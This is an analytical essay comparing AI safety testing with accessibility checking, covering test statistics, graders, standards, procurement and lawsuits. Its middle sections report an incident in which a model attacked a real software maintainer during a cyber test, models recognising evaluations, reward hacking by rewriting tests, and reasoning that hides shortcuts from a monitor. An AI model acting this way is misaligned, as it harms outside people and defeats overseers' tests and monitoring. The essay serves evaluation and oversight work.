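Studies of source code give more direct evidence of what teams do. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined code repositories for AI agents and sorted their tests into four groups. Conventional tests, such as checking that a function returns the right value, dominated. The study found that tests specific to agents were "much less systematic". Such tests include checking whether an agent oversteps its permissions, whether a malicious file or web page can redirect it, and how it uses tools over several steps.

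That doesn't show how many teams let such tests block a release, and good figures seem to be lacking. Counting pipeline steps would not give a reliable one. *Turn your CI/CD pipelines into strategic insights with AI* (2025), a blog post about a study of build pipelines, reports that only 36.2% of the repositories had a separate step for linting, which is much older and cheaper than evaluating a model. The post suggests that many projects run the linter inside another test step, where a count would miss it. The same could be true of AI evaluations, and many companies that deploy chatbots keep their code private. The available evidence suggests that the tools exist and many developers know about them, but that testing an agent's behaviour is not yet as routine as testing its code.

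### How little a clean result rules out

Suppose the edited chatbot passes all 300 runs, but in one conversation in 10,000 it tells a passenger to do something dangerous, such as crossing the tracks to reach another platform.

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 300, that is 0.9999^300, so the test has about a 97% chance of passing. If the chatbot then handles 10 million conversations, it will give the dangerous advice about 1,000 times.

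To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs enough clean runs that a behaviour that common would have only a 5% chance of never appearing. Solving 0.9999^n = 0.05 gives about 30,000 runs. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3 in n.

| Clean runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Highest rate not ruled out | Cases in 10 million conversations at that rate |
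|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 74% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

If each run takes ten seconds and the pipeline handles 50 at a time, 300 runs take a minute and 30,000 take an hour and 40 minutes. A large company could wait that long before a major release, but a team that edits its prompt several times a day probably wouldn't.

Even 30,000 runs is an optimistic figure because the formula assumes the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. The bus company's 300 runs come from only 60 conversations, which someone at the company made up. Running each of them 500 times would produce 30,000 runs but still reveal little about questions they don't cover.

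*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed case of any of the four models it tested sabotaging AI safety research. This is good evidence against frequent sabotage in the situations tested. Whether such a test can detect rarer sabotage depends on how many times researchers run it and whether their scenarios would provoke the behaviour.

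Testers can do much better than the table if they know which situations to test. If the chatbot gives the dangerous advice almost only when a passenger is about to miss the last train, and does so in one out of 20 of those conversations, 60 runs of that situation would catch it about 95% of the time. Finding such situations is the main reason for red-teaming, and for turning every serious complaint into a new test conversation. A small test is also good at catching large changes. If the new prompt makes the chatbot reveal booking details in a tenth of the conversations where someone asks for them, a few dozen runs will almost certainly show it. Rubinlake also argues that even a small set of representative tests is "better than shipping behavior changes blind".

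To catch rare behaviours, the company also has to monitor real conversations. It could release the new prompt to 1% of passengers first. Out of 10 million conversations, about 100,000 would use the new prompt and about ten of those would contain the dangerous advice. The company could withdraw the prompt if it noticed them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for shifting emphasis from tests before release towards staged release and live monitoring. A staged release still exposes some passengers to the fault, so it is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could kill someone.

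### Graders that make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the grader is always right. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, 300 runs will produce about three false alarms, and a rule that allows no failures will block a harmless edit about 95% of the time. In 30,000 runs, there will be about 300 false alarms and roughly three real cases of dangerous advice, so somebody would have to read about 100 flagged replies to find each real case.

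Deque's warning about false positives matters even more for AI safety tests. A developer who disputes an axe-core report can look at the button it flagged. With a chatbot, the developer and the grader may disagree about whether a reply was misleading, and running the test again may produce a different reply. Loosening the threshold until the alarms stop is easy, but it also lets real failures through.

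Graders also miss failures. If this one misses a fifth of the bad replies, the company needs about 37,000 runs with no flagged failures, instead of 30,000, to rule out the same failure rate.

A company can at least measure these errors by having people score a sample of the same replies. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, did this for a test that controlled releases of one language-model application. AISI has published a statistical framework for the same purpose, "LLM judges on trial". A team that has never compared its grader's scores with human scores doesn't know whether passing or failing its 95% threshold reflects the quality of the chatbot's replies or the grader's errors.

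### Models that recognise a test

A button with no accessible name has the same code whether a checker or a customer opens the page. The nearest exception in accessibility is the overlays that manipulated WAVE's results. A language model, by contrast, may find clues that it is being tested. When AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, the agent identified the institute by name. It also inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

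An incident in July 2026 made this problem harder to dismiss. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test computers had access to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

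*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 7% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 tried it in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did.

A fall from 60% to zero on the same test would be clear progress in accessibility, but it might not be here. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it said alignment 45% of the time. The newer Claude models considered this possibility much more often while they worked. They may be safer, or they may behave well because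 they recognise the test, and AISI says it can't tell which.

GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate the danger. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently with real targets. Its attacks should not be disregarded for that reason, because in the July incident Mythos 5 dismissed real people as simulated "personas" and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

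Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites an Anthropic measurement based on models' internal activity as well as their words. Awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider can't work out how far to discount a good result.

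Anyone who writes test conversations can also learn from the investigation, in which researchers replayed the July incident with up to 16 changes to the model's notes. Each change suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more changes the researchers made, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

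So the bus company has to test its refund agent by giving it a simulated refund tool and recording what it does. If the company only asked the agent whether it may pay a refund without approval, the agent could answer correctly and then issue the refund anyway in the middle of a long conversation. The agent is more likely to recognize that it is being tested when the tool is simulated, so the company should copy its real system closely, down to the format of the booking numbers.

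A grader also cannot rely on the model's own account of what it did. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### When a check becomes a training target

A developer whose model fails a test can train the model until it passes, but this can ruin the test. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so if hiding bad behaviour from the grader raises it, the model may learn to do that instead of behaving better.

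The best-studied case involves shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often mentions the shortcut. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, describes using a second model to read the reasoning of a model in training. The second model caught far more shortcuts this way than when it had only the actions and final outputs.

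A developer might then decide to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any model it released. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

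A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half.

In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. That supports Google's explanation, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

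Deployers can make a milder version of the same mistake without training anything. An engineer whose prompt fails four of the 60 conversations may add a sentence to the prompt for each failure. The prompt then passes, but the test no longer indicates how the chatbot will handle questions the engineer hasn't read. The same happens if the company fine-tunes the model on corrected versions of the failed replies.

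Accessibility teams repair exactly what the checker reports. This usually does no harm, because a button with a proper name is better, although a developer can also pass the check without improving the button by naming it "button". AI teams need to act on what their tests find too, but they can keep some test conversations away from the people who write the prompt and out of the training data, and base the release decision only on those. They also need to replace conversations that have leaked. This is more work than keeping axe-core up to date, and the bus company would have to do it for its own chatbot, because a published set of questions may end up in the next model's training data.

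### Which safety checks suit a linter

Some AI safety checks could meet Deque's rule of no false positives. The sorting below is an inference from how axe-core works and the evidence on graders, and no study has tested it.

| Requirement | Can a program decide it exactly? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call leaves a log entry | Yes, by comparing calls with entries | Whether the log reveals a problem |
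| Every irreversible tool has an approval step | Yes, once the team has marked the irreversible tools | Whether each request deserves approval |
| The current prompt and model version have an evaluation record | Yes, by comparing version numbers | Whether the evaluation tested the right things |
| The chatbot reveals no other passenger's booking number | Yes, in a test that uses invented numbers | Whether it gives away details in other words |
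| Refund answers are correct | Partly, where the fare rules give a single amount | Whether the wording misleads |
| The chatbot gives no harmful advice | No | Nearly everything |
| The chatbot does not deceive passengers | No | Nearly everything |

A missing approval step is the closest equivalent to a missing button name. The file that defines the chatbot's tools might describe the refund tool as `reversible: no` and `approval: none`. A linter can underline that combination as the engineer types, without predicting how the model will behave. The error message can include the problem and how to fix it, as axe-core's does.

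Some teams already write exact tests of this kind. One project in the repository study, oh-my-claudecode, checks that every prompt to its subordinate agents begins with a fixed header. It also rejects file paths that could lead an agent outside its permitted folder. These tests cover the code around the model, so they give the same result each time.

An engineer could avoid the warning by marking the refund tool as reversible. A partial remedy could follow the example of component libraries that require every button to have a label. A toolkit for building agents could treat every tool as irreversible until somebody marks it otherwise, and could send such changes to a second person for review. An engineer who forgets about approval would then get the safe setting by default.

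One objection is that exact checks cover the least important part of the problem. A chatbot with complete logs, an approval step and an up-to-date evaluation record can still tell a rail passenger to cross the tracks. Deque estimated that its automated tests caught 57% of accessibility issues. A comparable estimate for AI would require a large collection of known failures, sorted by whether an exact check would have caught them. Until somebody compiles one, a company that passes every exact check will not know what share of failures those checks would catch.

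It is probably better to use both exact checks and graded tests, but let them block changes under different conditions. Exact checks can block any change that fails them, because the developer can see the fault and repair it. Graded tests can block a change when results get much worse and chance is an unlikely explanation. Smaller differences and individual flagged replies can go to a person whose job includes reading them, much like the items on axe-core's "incomplete" list.

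Exact checks on a model's surroundings can also limit the damage when judgements about its behaviour are wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues call it essential to build test environments in which a model can't cause harm even if it tries. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as it normally did at the time, so staff would have learned nothing new from a warning about it. A more useful check would have blocked the test until somebody listed the permitted websites, and then enforced that list. If the list had left out GitHub, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer's project, whether or not it had concluded that the maintainer was real.

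## Standards, safety documents and purchasing rules for AI

The bus company wrote its own 60 test conversations and chose its own 95% threshold. A city that wants a similar chatbot can't compare that result with another vendor's, because the other vendor asked different questions. WCAG solved this problem for websites by giving vendors, buyers and courts one list of requirements. Several AI texts serve part of this purpose, but none lets an outsider test any finished product and say whether it passes.

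### What three kinds of text let a buyer test

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures the organisation uses to control its AI. ISO, the international standards body, describes it as the first international standard for such systems. According to NSF, which audits companies against the standard, the main clauses cover topics such as leadership, risk assessment and performance evaluation, and an annex lists controls for problems such as bias.

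An auditor at the bus company might ask who approves changes to the system prompt and when somebody last assessed the refund tool's risks. The company can pass if it has sensible procedures and records showing that staff follow them. The auditor doesn't have to test how the chatbot answers questions about refunds. A certificate therefore has the same weakness as the assertions in the WCAG 3 draft, since a company can follow its procedure and still release a bad chatbot. It is still better evidence than a vendor's own word, because an outsider has checked. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, specifies how certifiers should set the length of an audit, when they should return and how they should suspend or withdraw a certificate, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue.

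AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests what a model writes. When it came out in December 2024, MLCommons president Peter Mattson said companies had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety" (AIwire, 2024). The first version used more than 24,000 prompts in twelve published hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers did not see the test prompts in advance. Other models evaluate the replies, and each tested model gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. "Very Good" means fewer than half as many unacceptable replies as a reference model produces, and "Excellent" means fewer than one unacceptable reply in 1,000.

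The MLCommons benchmark is the closest of the three to WCAG, because it tests every model on the same hazards and grades them on the same scale. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked and says the results should help "inform purchasers". But version 1.0 covers only single questions and answers, and MLCommons excluded hazards that appear only in longer conversations. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how the chatbot responds to a passenger who argues with it for ten messages, or how an agent handles paying out a refund. MLCommons also warns of "considerable variance" between test results and actual behaviour, because the test uses a small sample of the unlimited possible prompts and the automatic graders make mistakes.

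The grade also depends on how the model is tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A city that requires "at least Very Good" in a tender needs to say which test it means.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is for companies that train models with many different uses. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission has endorsed it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, test these models for dangers such as help with making biological weapons, and report the results to the Commission. The developer also sets the level of risk it will accept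 and must justify its choice. Two developers can therefore both follow the Code while running different tests and accepting different levels of risk.

A city could ask for and receive a certificate, a grade and a signature, and still learn nothing about the bus company's refund tool.

### The EU's unfinished technical standards

The AI Act depends on technical standards much as the European Accessibility Act depends on EN 301 549. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the AI Act's standards, and the European Commission then checks them against the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission lists it in the Official Journal.

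These standards mostly concern high-risk AI, a legal category that includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. Three of them had reached the following stages by the summer of 2026:

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft out for comment from May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |

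Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives the adoption date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the logging date. EN 18286 is another standard for an organisation's procedures, so a company can use it to show that it manages its AI properly, but not that a particular hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to develop standards faster. Under a decision explained in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote on a draft that gets a positive response during the comment period. They then save the comments for the next version, which they start preparing as soon as the first is published. Companies get the standard sooner, but it may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

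Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties because the standards were not ready. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the logging standard appears on schedule, companies facing the 2027 deadline will have six months to apply it, and the Commission must complete its review in the same six months, so companies that start earlier will have to work from a draft.

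The Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. The ticket chatbot is probably covered by neither these rules nor the high-risk rules, because the bus company didn't develop the underlying model and answering questions about fares is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For products like this one, most of the pressure to test will have to come from customers.

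### Model cards and accessibility conformance reports

Developers of leading models usually publish a model card or a system card with each release. A model card describes the model, and a system card also covers the safeguards and tools around it, although developers use the two names loosely. According to Vought's (2025) memorandum to US federal agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, typical contents are a summary of the training, a list of risks and countermeasures, and benchmark scores.

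Vendors write their own accessibility conformance reports, just as AI developers write their own model cards, so neither document is independent. But the accessibility form has a row for each WCAG criterion, and every vendor has to answer all of them, while AI developers choose which tests to include in a model card. One developer may report that its model refused 99% of harmful requests and another 97%, but if they used different requests, the second model may be the safer one.

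| Document | Who fills it in | Same rows for every vendor? | Can a buyer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility conformance report | Vendor | Yes | Yes, by testing the product |
| Model or system card | Developer | No | Some test results, but hardly anything about training |
| Documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice | Developer | Yes | Partly, and some answers are only for regulators |
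| AILuminate report | MLCommons | Yes | Not exactly, because the official prompts are secret |

The Code's form shows that common rows are possible for AI. It has the same fields for every developer that signs, including the model's size, training data and energy use, and marks which answers are for regulators and which are for companies that build on the model. But a buyer can't learn from these answers how often the model gives dangerous advice.

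When developers choose what to document, the gaps are fairly predictable. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), examined cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Many of these cards describe small projects, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, found gaps among large developers too. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the index had changed its questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. These developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened once people were using the models. The gaps matter for purchasing because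 buyers want to know about limitations and real-world use more than almost anything else in a card.

An honest card can also mislead, because the developer's test results don't cover what the bus company has since changed. An honest accessibility report seldom has this problem, since a button without a name is unnamed in every customer's copy of the software. The city needs both the developer's card and a document from the bus company describing its changes. If the two contradict each other, the city should trust neither until it has run its own test.

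### What American agencies have to ask for

US federal agencies now buy AI under two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and a contract clause from GSA, the agency that also runs the yearly Section 508 survey.

The older memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, concerns value for money and risk. In it, Vought (2025) tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to work out early whether a system could affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Where practicable, agencies should see the system tested before they buy it, in conditions close to those of its intended use. The memorandum applies to tenders issued since 30 September 2025, but not to ordinary commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors.

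The later memorandum, M-26-04, followed an executive order against "woke AI". It requires contracts for language models to address two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must request at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the instructions the vendor has added to the model. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the memorandum in May, and Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon followed in October.

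Neither principle covers most of the problems that AI safety checks are meant to find. A neutral and truthful chatbot could still explain how to make a weapon or issue a refund that nobody approved. But the cards that agencies collect usually describe safety tests as well, and the memorandum already allows an agency to use the cards to compare bids on safety, without a new rule, if its tender lists safety among the criteria.

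GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026, after two drafts and much argument. It covers contracts in which the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or product with such a model as a material feature, if government data passes through what it buys. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause expressly includes document and productivity tools with AI features. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may stop using the model at any time. The contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful.

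Purchasing rules can also work against safety. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the clause's March draft would have let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. A developer that had trained its model to refuse certain dangerous but lawful requests might have had to undo that training to make the sale. GSA dropped both provisions in June, after industry criticism. Section 508 never raised this problem, because no federal buyer has a reason to want a less accessible product.

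The test for ideological content remains vague. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that the phrase "could mean very different things to different people". WCAG 1.0's call for "sufficient contrast" was also vague, but the worst result was a dispute about grey text, whereas an official could use this phrase to reject a vendor for political reasons. The final clause reduces that risk by asking contractors only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The June draft had required them to "ensure" compliance with the two principles.

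European public buyers have no compulsory clause of this kind. In March 2025, a network of buyers supported by the Commission published updated voluntary model clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for everything else. The postponement may have made these clauses more useful, because a hospital or city can use them to make a supplier accept duties on risk management, records and human oversight by contract before the law imposes them.

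### Who checks what arrives

Most agencies don't consistently verify what they receive under Section 508, and they could easily fail to verify AI purchases too. Under GSA's AI clause, contractors show that they comply by passing contract terms down to subcontractors, getting written assurances from them and keeping records of their own inquiries, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. All of this is paperwork from the seller. The government may run its own tests, but the clause doesn't require any agency to do so.

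The right is better designed than anything in Section 508. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that agencies can run their own benchmarks on the system as set up for their users, and that contractors must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. For the bus company's chatbot, that would mean testing the version with the refund tool and the rewritten prompt. Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor.

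Zava, who advises companies on running AI, wants private buyers to copy these terms but warns that "without your own suite, an evaluation window is just a countdown." A suite is a set of test cases with a method for scoring them. An agency that has never written one will spend the 30-day window deciding what to ask. It could start with the last 50 complaints from the public, which cost nothing to collect and describe failures that have already happened.

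Even a prepared buyer depends on companies it has no contract with. If a reseller supplies the chatbot and the developer retires the model, the reseller only has to tell the buyer within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. In an example from Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November, and OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November too. A team that used both had 61 days to replace the model and the tools for testing its replacement.

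This dependence is the biggest difference from accessibility. A city that rejects one firm's ticketing software can usually buy another's, but if it rejects the bus company's chatbot, the next vendor may well use the same model. Pullin and colleagues noted that the June draft made contractors responsible for AI providers that might not know they were supporting a federal contract. GSA can negotiate directly with developers through its OneGov programme, but *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) dates the first such deal with a small firm to October 2026. Large suppliers also have the staff to contest the terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it.

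Verification is cheaper when there are few developers. Thousands of vendors need thousands of accessibility audits, whereas a careful test of one widely used model is informative for everyone who builds on it. A correction by the developer also reaches all of them, like a repair to a shared page header. Buyers would benefit most if they pooled their results. M-25-22 required GSA to set up an online collection of purchasing knowledge, but only federal agencies in the executive branch can use it, so a city has to ask a federal agency for its test results on a model or repeat the tests.

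### Should AI standards expire?

pawn002, the critic of WCAG's contrast formula, thinks that AI standards are about to repeat WCAG's history. pawn002's own colour-checking tool made it so easy to find colours that passed that most of its users learned which ones did, but not why. When pawn002 wanted to add the newer contrast method, APCA, three groups inside the agency had to agree: people worried about delay, people worried about liability and people responsible for consistent rules. By then the old formula was in contracts and daily routines, so a better one was not enough to displace it. AI benchmarks are now entering agency guidance and policy documents in the same way.

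pawn002 proposes three remedies. Standards should have expiry dates and a set procedure for replacing a benchmark when better evidence appears. Whoever offers a test should have to prove that it catches the failures it is meant to detect, including for the people most at risk. And those people should have seats in the groups that write the standards, because a comment period lets them speak without giving them any say in the decision.

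The argument for expiry is stronger for AI than for websites. Leaked test questions need replacing even if understanding of safety hasn't improved, whereas a contrast ratio stays the same however many people measure it.

A requirement with a fixed end date is riskier. If WCAG 2.0 had lapsed after five years, in December 2013, toolmakers, buyers and courts would have had no common text until its successor appeared in June 2018. M-26-04 contains a sunset clause, although pawn002 writes that AI evaluation frameworks have none. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, even if agencies have found it useful, and a vendor that dislikes it can wait for it to expire.

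It would be safer for an AI standard to change its test questions but keep its requirements, much as W3C updates its techniques but not its success criteria. The standard could keep the same list of hazards and the rule that irreversible actions need approval, and replace the questions every year. For a few months, testers would run the old and new questions on the same models, so that buyers could tell whether a lower grade came from a worse model or a harder test. The contract would have to state that the questions will change, or a regulator may object, as the US Justice Department objected to WCAG's changing explanatory pages.

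Proof that a test works is the most practical of the three proposals, because anyone can start by planting a fault. The bus company could make a copy of its chatbot that pays refunds without approval, then see whether the 60 test conversations expose the fault. If they don't, a clean result for the real chatbot means little. A planted fault can't show that the test would catch a failure nobody has thought of, or a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Even so, contracts should not rely on a benchmark that misses faults its own authors planted.

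Seats on standards committees are harder to arrange for the people AI systems affect. pawn002's examples include disabled users who rely on an agent for everyday tasks and applicants who could lose a benefit through a system's mistake. As with WCAG, unpaid seats would mostly go to people whose employers send them. Questions about who writes the EU's AI standards have already reached the European Ombudsman, in a case where the complainant had asked the Commission about the drafting committee's transparency rules and mix of experts. A buyer can involve affected people sooner and at less cost. Before the city signs, it could pay a dozen passengers, some of them blind, to try to get a refund from the chatbot, and make the result a condition of the contract.

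## Lawsuits and liability for AI developers

A city's contract can require a chatbot to pass a refund test, but a passenger whom the chatbot harms has no say in that contract and may have to sue. American lawsuits over inaccessible websites are easy to bring because they meet five conditions, and AI cases seldom meet all five.

| Condition | Suit over a website | Suit over an AI system |
|---|---|---|
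| A plaintiff who knows about the harm | A blind customer can't finish an order | Obvious after a death, but often not after a wrong answer |
| A fault visible from outside | Anyone can open the page | Conversations are private, and the company holds the test records |
| Cheap proof | A free scan finds a nameless button | Experts may have to argue about what caused the harm |
| Recoverable legal fees | The losing company pays | Each side usually pays its own |
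| A standard to name as the remedy | WCAG | None that an outsider can test a product against |

A Canadian case comes close to meeting them. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot wrote and awarded him about C$650 in damages. Moffatt had a screenshot and didn't need a lawyer. But C$650 is far less than the cost of testing a chatbot properly, so an award like this changes little unless many customers claim.

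Larger American cases depend on lawyers who take a share of the damages instead of a fee. These lawyers have good reason to accept a case about a death and refuse one about a bus fare, even if a chatbot gives thousands of passengers the same wrong answer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it soon after he turned 14 in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

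In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the company had marketed the app as safe for children 12 and over. She said that one chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult when her son confided suicidal thoughts.

Garcia's main claims included strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Character.AI argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

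That distinction is useful to engineers because a team can add an age check or a crisis alert without deciding which opinions a chatbot may express. The distinction is harder to apply to the chatbot's replies, because its design determines what it writes.

The company also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. According to a report published by Middle Tennessee State University, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the words were speech "at this stage", though she let the company assert its users' right to receive them. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also considers the ruling mistaken. Their objection is serious when a plaintiff blames a chatbot's opinions, because fear of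 liability could lead companies to block lawful conversation about suicide or grief. It is much weaker when the plaintiff claims that an app for teenagers had no age check.

Google also remained a defendant. Conway accepted that a company could be liable as the maker of a component. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations behind this, including that Google built the original model and helped integrate its technology into the app. On similar reasoning, a passenger harmed by the bus company's chatbot might also sue the model's developer. Both companies would then have a reason to test the product, but each could also blame the other for the fault.

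*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Garcia and the companies later settled, which left the questions about products and speech unresolved. When Garcia testified, her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages, but she still had not seen them. The company had classed them as trade secrets. Unlike a blind customer, who can record a failed purchase, a bereaved parent may have to sue just to obtain the evidence.

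Character.AI issued safety updates after news of the suit, according to Futurism, and pointed to them after Conway's ruling. In November 2025 it also stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations, giving news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. The company did not cite the lawsuit, but the suit had produced much of that news coverage, so it may have contributed indirectly.

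### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from talking to his family.

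The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but the company did nothing. OpenAI could end such conversations automatically, as it already did to block requests for copyrighted material, according to the complaint as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they are right, the fault is nearly as specific as a missing label, because a developer can write a rule that ends or escalates a flagged conversation and test whether it works.

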